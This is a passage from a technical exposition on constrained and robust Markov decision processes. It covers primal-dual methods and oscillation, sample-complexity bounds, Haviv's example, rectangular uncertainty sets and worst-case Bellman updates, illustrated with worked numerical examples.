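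An optimal policy must maximise the Lagrangian, meet every limit, and reach any limit whose multiplier is positive. Optimising the reward adjusted by the multipliers guarantees only the first condition. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays, so knowing his strategy gives her no reason to randomise. She still has to randomise, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy to exploit hers.

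*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with long-run averages. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. From the middle it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two moves with a fair coin at every step is optimal and puts the robot in each place a third of the time. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which makes a step in any of the three places worth the same. Every policy then maximises the weighted reward, even one that never leaves the first region.

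### A primal-dual algorithm

In practice, the right multiplier isn't known in advance, so primal-dual algorithms adjust it while they search for a policy. The policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. With one limit d, a basic version works as follows.

1. Set the price λ to zero.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc.
3. Compute the expected cost C of the resulting policy.
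4. Add η(C − d) to the price, where η is a step size, and keep the result between zero and a fixed upper bound.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then output the mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random at the start of a run and keeps it.

Step 4 moves λ downhill on the dual function, whose slope at λ is d − C, so λ rises when the policy's cost C is above the limit d and falls when it is below. The upper bound on λ has to be above λ*, and we can use the bound from the Slater condition to choose it.

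For the machine with η = 1, the first seven rounds all choose fast, and the price climbs by 0.626 each time.

| Round | Price | Policy | Repair cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 2.13 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 3.76 | fast | 2.13 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 4.38 | slow | 0.83 | 3.71 |
| 9 | 3.71 | fast | 2.13 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 4.33 | slow | 0.83 | 3.66 |

From then on, the policy switches back and forth and the multiplier stays near 37/9. Since the multiplier starts at zero and never hits either bound again, it equals the running total of each round's cost minus the limit. It never exceeds 4.74, so after 100 rounds the average cost of the policies is less than 0.05 above the limit. In the long run, the policy chooses fast in 51.9 per cent of rounds, which matches the probability used in the initial draw in the previous section, and the mixture earns 76.17.

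*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that a version of this algorithm always brings the mixture's return and cost within ε of their targets. The number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε².

### Oscillation and its remedies

The last policy has no such guarantee. The machine's algorithm ends on either fast or slow no matter how long it runs, and a smaller step size only brings the multiplier closer to 37/9. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that mixture policies are awkward to use because they require storing every intermediate policy, and the one drawn may badly violate the limits. Engineers therefore tend to deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee.

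*ReLOAD* (2023) argues informally that extreme limits rarely cause oscillation, because one reward then dominates and the problem is close to an ordinary MDP. With a repair limit above 2.13, for instance, the machine's multiplier would stay at zero and the algorithm would choose fast in every round. A CMDP is only worth using for the limits in between, where oscillation is more likely.

One remedy is to change the Lagrangian so that the best policy no longer jumps. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, add a small bonus for randomising and a small quadratic term in the multipliers. The best policy for a given multiplier is then a unique mix of fast and slow, which shifts gradually as the multiplier changes. They prove that with small enough steps and bonuses, the policies themselves approach the optimum for any number of limits. The randomising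 bonus also smooths the corner at 37/9 in the machine's dual function. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the resulting gradient, whose component for each limit is the difference between the policy's cost and that limit.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares several methods in a computational experiment. A standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended on a policy that violated the constraint. A method that adjusts the multiplier by feedback control hardly oscillated, but its return was far from optimal. The paper's two methods, one of them regularised, came close to the best feasible policy.

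Lu and colleagues instead use the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty. When a limit's multiplier is positive, the penalty near the limit is (β/2)(C − d)², where β sets its strength. In the machine example, all policies have the same score at a multiplier of 37/9 before the penalty is added. The penalty breaks this tie in favor of policies whose expected cost is exactly 1.5. The only such stationary policy runs fast with probability 0.480. However, the square of an expected total is not a sum of step-by-step rewards, so each round is no longer an ordinary MDP. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy is ε-optimal after a number of gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁶, which is very large for small ε. On simulated control tasks, though, their method performed about as well as heavily engineered alternatives.

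Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the oscillation and make it part of the policy. Their controller chooses actions based on the current state and multipliers, and it must keep updating the multipliers for as long as it runs. They prove that its long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that its expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

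### Learning the transition probabilities

So far the kernel has been known, but Vaswani and colleagues also consider a planner who has to estimate it from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They distinguish relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the limit by ε, from strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit. In both cases the policy's return must be within ε of the best feasible return, with high probability.

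Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, builds an estimated model, and runs the primal-dual loop on it with a slightly altered limit. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit by 3ε/8, so that some policy meets it with room to spare even if none does in the true problem. For strict feasibility, it tightens the limit so that estimation errors don't make the policy exceed the true limit. The algorithm also adds tiny random amounts to the rewards and rounds the multipliers to a grid. This leaves a finite list of possible multipliers, each with a clear best policy, so the proof can bound the estimation error for all of them at once.

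With S states, A actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the number of samples grows as

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for relaxed feasibility
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) for strict feasibility,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ζ is the most that any policy can leave unspent under the limit. The relaxed rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so a constraint adds essentially no difficulty if small violations are acceptable.

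The strict rate is higher because tightening the limit by Δ lowers the best return by about λ*Δ. The multiplier λ* can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ), so the planner has to estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ to lose no more than ε in return. Replacing ε in the relaxed rate with this smaller error gives the strict rate. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

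The strict rate is 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times the relaxed one. For γ = 0.9 and the machine's slack of 0.674, this factor is about 220. With a repair limit of 0.9, the slack would be only 0.074 and the factor about 18,000. These factors compare worst-case rates and don't predict the ratio for a two-state machine, but they show how much a guarantee of no violation can raise the rate when the limit is barely achievable.

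A simulator that can start from any state is often unavailable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a learner that has to act in the real process, in episodes of H steps. To encourage exploration, the algorithm overestimates the rewards and underestimates the costs of actions it has rarely tried. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, so H plays much the same role as 1/(1 − γ).

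When there are too many states to list, sample bounds have to depend on some structure in the problem instead of on SA. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in n known features. Its rates with a simulator are n²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) and n²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²), which do not depend on the number of states.

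Even strict feasibility covers only the policy the algorithm returns at the end. A learner in the real process also incurs costs along the way, and most guarantees for primal-dual methods let an episode over the cost limit cancel against one under it. Müller and colleagues point out that a learner could alternate between the two forever and have zero total violation. If each round of the algorithm for the machine were a real run, the total violation after 1,000 rounds would be less than 5 if rounds under the limit offset rounds over it, but about 327 if only the rounds over the limit counted.

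Müller and colleagues' regularised algorithm was the first efficient primal-dual method with a guarantee that excludes such cancellation. Its total constraint violation, with no credit for episodes that stay under the limit, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that methods based on the linear program already had such guarantees, though they are harder to scale. Neither kind of method guarantees that every episode is safe. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its guarantees cover cumulative violations and do not imply safety in each episode.

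### Haviv's example

An optimal policy under a limit can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gave an example, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through its numbers. A process starts in state x and may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in certain "bad" states in the long run. With probability 0.5 it moves to a group of states that pays nothing, where it stays forever and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the planner makes the only decision. Action a leads to a group that pays $10 per step, where the process spends at most 5 per cent of its time in bad states. Action b leads to a group that pays $20 per step, where it spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states.

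When planning from x, the planner has to choose action a, because b would make the expected share of bad states 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 15 per cent, above the limit of 12.5 per cent. Once the process reaches y, the unlucky branch can no longer happen. A planner who solves the problem again from y, with the same limit, finds that b is allowed and gives twice the reward of a.

Chong and colleagues explain the conflict by tracking how much of the limit is left. The unlucky branch contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 for the branch through y. Since that branch has probability 0.5, the limit at y is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 per cent, and a is optimal under that limit. They also prove that if a multiplier supports the optimal policy from x, the policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the same multiplier in every state it can reach. A planner who keeps the same multiplier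 at y would therefore stick with a, but would switch to b if they applied the original limit there instead. Similarly, the machine's expected repair cost after a breakdown is above the original limit, but fast and slow still tie at 37/9.

The remaining limit can also become far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30 per cent, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because such an unlikely event barely affects the average.

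Applying the limit to each run would rule out the squandering, but in Haviv's example no policy could meet a limit of 12.5 per cent in every run, because half of all runs end up in the group that is bad 20 per cent of the time. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the decision can influence, which here means the two groups reachable from y. Action b is then optimal from both x and y, which makes the plan consistent, but the expected share of bad states from x is 15 per cent, above the original limit.

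## What does a robust MDP assume about errors in the model?

The learning algorithms in the previous section estimate an unknown kernel from as many samples as they need. Often the data are fixed and few, and the planner has to commit to a policy anyway. A robust MDP replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set U of kernels and judges each policy by the worst of them. If R(π, P) is the return of policy π under kernel P, the problem is to

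maximise over π: min over P in U of R(π, P),

where π may use the whole history and choose at random. A kernel that attains the minimum is a worst-case kernel for π, and there is always one if U is closed. The rewards usually stay known. Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards as the easier case, because the return is linear in them.

Suppose the machine's operator estimates that running fast has a breakdown probability of 0.3, and allows two standard errors either side, giving a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The operator also knows that running slow has a breakdown probability of exactly 0.1. Running fast then guarantees a return of only 68.97, while running slow guarantees 73.39. The robust operator therefore runs slow, and gives up 5.35 if the estimate of 0.3 is correct. If U contains the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy earns at least its guaranteed return with at least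 that probability.

Researchers often treat the problem as a zero-sum game against an opponent called nature. The planner announces a policy, and nature then picks the kernel in U that minimizes the policy's value. The game is asymmetric because the policy can react to events at every step, while nature chooses one kernel at the start and keeps it. The opponent is just a way to describe the minimum over U and does not imply that breakdowns are malicious.

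### Where the model came from

Grand-Clément names Satia and Lave (1973) as the first paper on robust MDPs. White and Eldeib (1994) and Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) also let the transition probabilities range over a polytope. Most later work builds on two 2005 papers, by Nilim and El Ghaoui and by Iyengar, which had both circulated as technical reports since 2002. Iyengar's report, *Robust dynamic programming*, took "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider, who had used it for decision-makers with several prior beliefs. This assumption of independence means that nature's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. It is central to the abstract of the published version, Iyengar (2005).

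Iyengar worked independently of Nilim and El Ghaoui, who were routing aircraft. According to Iyengar, their report gave a robust version of Bellman's recursion but did not show that its solution was the value of the robust problem, a result that requires some form of rectangularity. Iyengar also acknowledged that they were the first to show how to compute the recursion efficiently for sets built from confidence regions. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) then introduced a weaker rectangularity assumption, now called s-rectangularity, and showed how serious the difficulties can be without any such assumption.

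### What goes wrong with an arbitrary set

With an arbitrary uncertainty set, stationary policies may no longer be enough, as Grand-Clément shows with a set of only two kernels. The process starts in state s₀, where the planner chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead straight back to s₀. The kernels differ in which action leads to the good state, and the planner doesn't know which kernel is the true one.

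A stationary policy that always takes the same action guarantees nothing, because nature picks the kernel that makes it wrong every time. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to s₀. It reaches the good state half the time under either kernel, and with γ = 0.9 its return is

½ × 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37.

But one visit is enough to learn which kernel nature picked. A planner who tosses the coin once, looks at where the process went, and takes the right action from then on guarantees

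0.9 × (½ + 0.81 / 0.19) = 4.29.

This is not far below the 4.74 that someone who knew the kernel from the start would earn. The policy has to depend on what happened at the first visit as well as on the current state and the time.

Learning helps here because the set contains no kernel between its two. If nature could also choose a kernel under which both actions reach the good state half the time, the planner would have nothing to learn, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37. A larger set can therefore simplify the planner's problem, though the guarantee is lower.

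Another difficulty arises when transitions from two states depend on the same unknown probability p. Suppose only the first step counts (γ = 0) and rewards depend on the next state. From state A, the planner's best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. From state B, the planner can either take a reward of 0 or gamble, and the gamble gives 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Nature picks p between 0 and 1.

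If the process starts in B, the planner should never gamble, because nature would set p = 0. Now suppose it starts in A or B with equal probability. A planner who never gambles is guaranteed nothing, because nature sets p = 1 to spoil A. But the gamble wins when p = 1. Gambling half the time in B earns 0.25 on average at either extreme of p, and this is the best guarantee. The right behaviour in B therefore depends on how likely the process was to start there, as it did under a cost limit, and no policy is best for every starting distribution. This problem arises only when the start is random. Grand-Clément notes that there is always a policy that is optimal from every known starting state, since the planner can remember where the process began and follow the matching plan.

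### Even checking a policy can be hard

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, computing the worst-case return of even a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every node exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard.

Let each node be a state, with a reward of 1 at one "home" node and nothing elsewhere. There is only one action, so the planner has no decision to make. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the network's links, but the probabilities into each node must also add up to 1, so the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of nodes, n. Nature lowers the return by delaying these visits. For a given average gap, irregular visits yield a higher return than regular ones, because discounting makes an early visit gain more than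 a late one loses. The lowest conceivable return is therefore 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature achieves it only if the process reaches home exactly every n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. With ten nodes and γ = 0.9, determining whether the worst-case return is 1.535 or something higher would also determine whether the network has such a cycle.

The difficulty in this proof comes from the condition on incoming probabilities, which links nature's choices in different states. It does not come from the shape of the set, which is a convex polytope described by simple linear conditions.

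With only two kernels, we can easily evaluate a policy by computing its return under each and taking the lower one, but finding a good policy can still be hard. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for policies that use only the current state and the time. In the proof, the planner goes through a list of whole numbers and marks each one left or right. The planner's loss is the sum of the numbers marked left under one kernel and the sum of those marked right under the other, so the worst case is the larger sum. This equals half the overall total only if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard. Tossing a fair coin for each number would give an expected loss of half the total without finding such a split, so Li adds a second choice after each number that penalises such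 randomising.

Li also gives a small example with two kernels in which a policy is better than all similar policies but is not the best overall. Methods that improve a policy by small steps can get stuck there, which doesn't happen in an ordinary MDP.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

Rectangularity removes the ties between nature's choices. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if

U = the product, over all pairs (s, a), of sets U(s, a),

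where U(s, a) contains the permitted next-state distributions for that pair. Nature picks one distribution from each U(s, a), and every combination is a kernel in U. A set is s-rectangular if

U = the product, over all states s, of sets U(s),

where each member of U(s) is a whole list of distributions, one for every action in s. Nature picks one list for each state. Within a state, its choice for one action may restrict its choice for another. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

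The table shows the difference for a process with two states and two actions. Each entry is the probability that the next state is state 2, and nature can set each of w, x, y and z to any value between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | State 1, action a | State 1, action b | State 2, action a | State 2, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | 0.5 + w | 0.5 + x | 0.5 + y | 0.5 + z |
| s-rectangular only | 0.5 + w | 0.5 − w | 0.5 + y | 0.5 − y |
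| neither | 0.5 + w | 0.5 − w | 0.5 + w | 0.5 − w |

Grand-Clément gives a simple test for s-rectangularity. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in it, every kernel built by copying each state's probabilities from one or the other is also in the set. The set in the last row of the table fails because it has no kernel that combines state 1's probabilities at w = 0.1 with state 2's at w = −0.1. The example with A and B fails for the same reason. The set with the good and bad states passes because its two kernels differ only in s₀.

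In practice, sa-rectangular sets come from estimating each state-action pair separately and allowing a margin of error around each estimate. In a typical s-rectangular set, all the actions in a state share one margin.

### Which policies are enough

The machine's only uncertain probabilities are in Working, so any uncertainty set for it is s-rectangular. Suppose a fault adds a total of 0.3 to the two breakdown probabilities, but nobody knows how this splits between the speeds. Running fast then breaks the machine with probability 0.3 + w, and running slow breaks it with probability 0.4 − w, where w is between 0 and 0.3.

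If the operator always runs fast, nature puts the whole fault on running fast, and the return is 64.94. Always running slow guarantees 58.82. Choosing between fast and slow with a fair coin at each working step guarantees 68.44, because the average breakdown probability is then 0.35 whatever nature does.

No policy can guarantee more than 68.44. If nature sets w = 0.212, the breakdown probabilities are 0.512 and 0.188, and both speeds return 68.44, as does every other policy, including those that remember the past. The highest value the operator can guarantee therefore equals the lowest value nature can hold the operator to. This equality holds for every closed, convex, s-rectangular set, and it is why a stationary policy is enough for such sets. Randomising here keeps nature from choosing the errors that most hurt a single action, whereas under a cost limit it lets the policy use exactly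 the permitted cost.

The set becomes sa-rectangular if the fault can raise each speed's probability separately by up to 0.3. Nature then raises both probabilities fully, to 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the operator does. The coin now guarantees only 62.07, so the operator should always run fast. In general, nature's best reply in an sa-rectangular problem doesn't depend on which action the planner takes, so the planner gains nothing by hiding the action. A deterministic stationary policy is optimal, even if the set isn't convex.

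Finally, suppose the fault affects only one speed, so w is either 0 or 0.3. The set is still s-rectangular but no longer convex. The coin is still the best stationary policy, with the same guarantee of 68.44, but an operator who records breakdowns at each speed gradually learns which speed has the fault and can guarantee more. Grand-Clément's results for closed sets are as follows.

| Uncertainty set | Policies that are enough |
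|---|---|
| sa-rectangular, convex or not | stationary and deterministic |
| s-rectangular and convex | stationary, but may have to randomise |
| s-rectangular, not convex | may have to use the history |
| not rectangular | may have to use the history, and may depend on the starting distribution |

In the convex s-rectangular case, if nature can vary a state's probabilities in k independent ways, the planner never has to randomise among more than k + 1 actions in that state. The machine's fault can vary in one way, so two actions are enough. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, though. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, whole-number rewards and γ = ½ in which the only optimal stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A linear program with rational inputs has a rational solution if it has any, so no such program for the policy, like the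 one for a constrained MDP, can give this answer exactly.

### Why rectangularity restores state-by-state reasoning

Bellman's method works for an ordinary MDP because the planner can choose the best action in each state separately, and any combination of choices is a policy. Under s-rectangularity, nature can also choose separately in each state, and any combination of its choices is an allowed kernel. When the planner's stationary policy π is fixed, nature therefore faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions in state s are the members of U(s), its policies are kernels, and its reward is the negative of the planner's.

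All the ordinary MDP theory then applies to nature's problem, so the same kernel in U is worst for π from every starting state, and value iteration finds the worst-case return. The worst-case Bellman operator adds the planner's choice to the same recursion.

This reasoning fails in the example with A and B because the two states share p. If the states are treated separately, the worst case is p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, and the planner can guarantee nothing from either. But no kernel in the set combines these two values, and from the random start the planner can guarantee 0.25. Treating the states separately is safe because it never overstates the guarantee, but here it understates the guarantee from the random start.

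### Could a weaker assumption do the same?

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which uncertainty sets allow a planner to evaluate policies recursively, state by state. Earlier papers had each proposed one kind of set and shown it was sufficient. Grand-Clément et al. looked for a condition that was also necessary, and found that in full generality only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets qualify. Their proof depends on whether one kernel can solve nature's one-step problems in all states at once, whatever numbers those problems contain.

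The recursion has to work for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, so it may still work for one particular reward function when the set isn't rectangular. The exact condition also concerns the set's convex hull, which adds all mixtures of its kernels. Grand-Clément illustrates this with two states and one unknown probability in each. If nature can choose only the four corners of a square, the set is rectangular. Adding the centre of the square breaks rectangularity but doesn't change the worst case, because the centre is never strictly worse for the planner than every corner.

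The most important qualification is that the rewards may depend on the next state. In an ordinary MDP we can replace such a reward with its expected value, but in a robust MDP that expected value changes with the kernel. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, as the machine's do, some other sets also allow the recursion. The best known are r-rectangular sets, in which all the distributions are fixed mixtures of a few shared factors and nature picks each factor separately. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a policy has the same worst-case value over such a set as over a larger, rectangular one, so linking the probabilities in this way does not make the worst case less severe.

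A planner may also want one policy that is best from every starting distribution, even if it is hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed convex set, such a policy is guaranteed to exist whatever the rewards and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular. So rectangularity is close to the weakest assumption that works for any problem a planner might face.

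### What if the kernel can change over time?

So far, nature has chosen one kernel and kept it. Iyengar calls this the static model and compares it with a dynamic model, in which nature can choose again at every visit to a state-action pair. Nature has more options in the dynamic model, so the planner's worst case can't be better there. If the set is sa-rectangular and the policy is stationary, the worst case is the same in both models. The policy acts the same way at every visit, so the transition distribution that is worst at one visit is also worst at the next.

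For an s-rectangular set, the answer also depends on when nature moves. If nature chooses after seeing the current state but before seeing the action, every stationary policy again has the same worst-case return as against a fixed kernel. The best guarantee over all policies is also the same if the set is convex. If it isn't, the guarantee can be lower against a changing kernel, because the planner can't learn it as it could a fixed one. In the example with the good and bad states, the guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37 because the planner can no longer learn anything about the second visit from the first.

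If nature also sees the action before choosing its move, it can treat each action separately, and the problem becomes the one for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains U. In the machine with the shared fault, nature could then put the whole fault on whichever speed the coin selected, which would lower the best guarantee from 68.44 to 64.94.

The difference can be much larger for a set that isn't rectangular, even if nature can't see the current state. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and no decisions, and the process earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, another sends both to the second, and nature can also mix them. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, the return under the worst fixed mixture is 4.99. If nature instead alternates between the two kernels so that the process changes state at every step,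 the return is 0.

Iyengar warned that rectangularity can misdescribe what the planner knows, and gave the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The unknown number of blue balls affects both stages, but a rectangular set lets nature use a different number at each. Suppose there are between 10 and 50 blue balls. The chance of drawing red is one third whatever the number. But nature could use 10 blue balls for the first stage, so that the ball is not green with probability 40/90, and 50 for the second, so that a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/80. The worst-case chance of red would then be one sixth.

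Whether the dynamic model is appropriate often depends on how quickly the process returns to the same state. Iyengar compares two routing problems with uncertain delays. On a road network, a driver may take so long to return to a junction that the traffic has changed, so it is reasonable to let nature choose again. A data network sends packets through the same node many times before its delays change, so the unknown delay is effectively fixed and the dynamic model is too pessimistic. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, a planner who will only use stationary policies doesn't have to choose between the static and dynamic models, because both give each policy the same worst-case return.

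## How does the worst-case Bellman operator find a robust policy?

With a rectangular uncertainty set, the planner can build nature's choice into the one-step update of an ordinary MDP and solve the robust problem by repeating the new update. This update is the worst-case Bellman operator, T. For an sa-rectangular set,

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ].

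The worst-case Bellman operator adds only a minimum over the transition probabilities in U(s, a) to the ordinary one. Given a table v of state values, nature moves probability towards next states with low values, as far as U(s, a) allows. Each action then has a single worst-case score, and the planner takes the action with the highest score.

For an s-rectangular set, the planner may have to randomise. The maximum then runs over action probabilities π(a), and the minimum over lists in U(s) with one distribution pₐ for every action:

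(Tv)(s) = max over π, min over lists in U(s), of Σ π(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ pₐ(s′) v(s′) ].

If the set is also sa-rectangular, nature can minimise each bracket separately. The sum is then a weighted average of fixed numbers, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the second formula reduces to the first.

### Why repeated updates converge

T is monotone, meaning that raising some entries of v never lowers an entry of Tv. For any fixed choice of the planner's action probabilities and nature's list, the score is a reward plus γ times an average of v with non-negative weights, so it can't fall when v rises. Taking a minimum and then a maximum preserves this property.

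T is also a contraction. Suppose u and v differ by at most d in every state, and fix the planner's action probabilities. If we replace v by u but keep nature's best reply to v, the score rises by at most γd. Nature's best reply to u can't give a higher score than that, so the worst-case score under u is at most γd above the one under v. Swapping u and v shows that it is also at most γd below. Since this holds for all action probabilities, the maxima over them also differ by at most γd.

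T therefore has exactly one fixed point v*, and each update multiplies the distance to it by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP.

### Where rectangularity comes in

Grand-Clément points out that neither proof uses rectangularity. For any closed set of kernels, we can let U(s) contain every list that a kernel in the set has at s. Repeatedly applying the operator still converges to a fixed point v*. But without rectangularity, v* may not be the return of any policy against any kernel in the set.

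Rectangularity lets us link v* to an actual policy and kernel. In each state, we let π* use the action probabilities that attain the maximum in Tv*, and we take the worst list for those probabilities. Because the set is rectangular, these lists together form a kernel P* in U. The ordinary one-step update for π* under P* leaves v* unchanged, so v* is the return of π* under P*. Under any other kernel in U, the same update gives at least v* in every state. By monotonicity, repeating the update never lowers the values, and they converge to the return of π* under that kernel, which is therefore at least v* in every state.

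No other stationary policy guarantees more. If a policy guarantees the table w, then Tw is at least w everywhere, because T uses the best action probabilities against w. Applying T repeatedly never lowers the table and converges to v*, so v* is at least w.

To rule out history-dependent policies as well, we need a kernel against which no policy can exceed v*. In the sa-rectangular case, we build this kernel by choosing the worst distribution against v* for every state-action pair. The resulting kernel is in U, and v* satisfies its ordinary Bellman equation, so v* is the best return in that ordinary MDP. For a convex s-rectangular set, the minimax theorem provides such a kernel by swapping the maximum and minimum in each state's one-step problem. The theorem applies there because, for a fixed v, the one-step score is linear in the policy and linear in the kernel. Grand-Clément stresses that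 it does not apply directly to the whole discounted return, which is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel.

When U is not rectangular, nature's worst lists may not together form a kernel in U. Applying T then solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U, so the result can understate the guarantee for U, as in the earlier example with states A and B. When U is s-rectangular but not convex, v* is still the guarantee of the best stationary policy.

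### Nature's problem for a single action

Each update in an sa-rectangular problem requires finding the smallest possible value of Σ p(s′) v(s′) for every state and action. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10,000 small optimisation problems per update. For many common sets, these problems are linear programs, but Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) warn in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* that a standard solver's running time can grow with the cube of the number of states. Methods that use the shape of the set are much faster.

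One of their examples has four possible next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal average is 2.6, and how far nature can lower it depends on the uncertainty set.

Suppose first that each probability may be up to 0.1 above or below its nominal value. Nature starts by setting every probability to its lower limit, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.6, so nature must assign the remaining 0.4, and it does so in order of value, starting with the worst state. The state worth 1 takes 0.2 and reaches its upper limit, and the state worth 2 takes the other 0.2. The average falls to 2.2. This is optimal for nature because any other assignment would give some of the 0.4 to a better state while a worse one still had room, and moving it to the worse state would lower the average.

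An L1 ball instead limits the total change from the nominal distribution p̄, so that Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ξ. (Total variation distance is half of this sum, so limiting it to ξ/2 gives the same set.) Moving an amount m of probability from one state to another adds 2m to the sum, so nature can move at most ξ/2 in total. It takes probability from the most valuable states first and moves it all to the least valuable one. With ξ = 0.4, nature moves 0.2 from the state worth 4 to the state worth 1, and the average falls to 2.0.

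Ho and colleagues follow this solution as ξ grows from zero. The average falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of ξ until the state worth 4 has no probability left, at ξ = 0.4. It then falls at a rate of 1 until ξ = 1, and at 0.5 until ξ = 1.8, when the process is certain to reach the worst state. If changing some states' probabilities uses up more of the limit than changing others', moving probability to the worst state doesn't always lower the average the most. A state may even gain probability at first and lose it later.

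A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball limits the relative entropy

Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̄(s′) ) ≤ κ.

This set is curved, so sorting is not enough, but one Lagrange multiplier reduces the problem to a single unknown. Put a price α > 0 on relative entropy and let nature minimise

Σ p(s′) v(s′) + α [ Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̄(s′) ) − κ ].

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities still adding up to 1, shows that p(s′) must be proportional to p̄(s′) exp(−v(s′)/α). Nature shrinks the probability of each state by a factor that falls exponentially with its value. Substituting this back gives the dual problem, which is to maximise over α > 0

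−α log Σ p̄(s′) exp(−v(s′)/α) − ακ.

This function is concave in α, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum, however many next states there are. By strong duality, the maximum equals nature's minimum. In the example with κ = 0.1, the best α is about 1.98 and the average falls to 2.20. If κ is at least log 10, or about 2.30, nature can put all the probability on the state worth 1, and the dual function approaches 1 as α goes to zero.

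The last common set is a contamination set. With probability 1 − ε the next state comes from the nominal distribution, and with probability ε from any distribution nature likes. Nature then simply sends the process to the worst state, so the minimum is

(1 − ε) Σ p̄(s′) v(s′) + ε min v.

This needs no sorting or search, because one pass through v finds the minimum for every state-action pair. With ε = 0.2, the weighted average is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.28.

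| Set | Worst probabilities for the states worth 4, 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| nominal model only | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 | 2.60 |
| contamination, ε = 0.2 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.32, 0.28 | 2.28 |
| intervals of ±0.1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 | 2.20 |
| KL ball, κ = 0.1 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.49, 0.20 | 2.20 |
| L1 ball, ξ = 0.4 | 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 2.00 |

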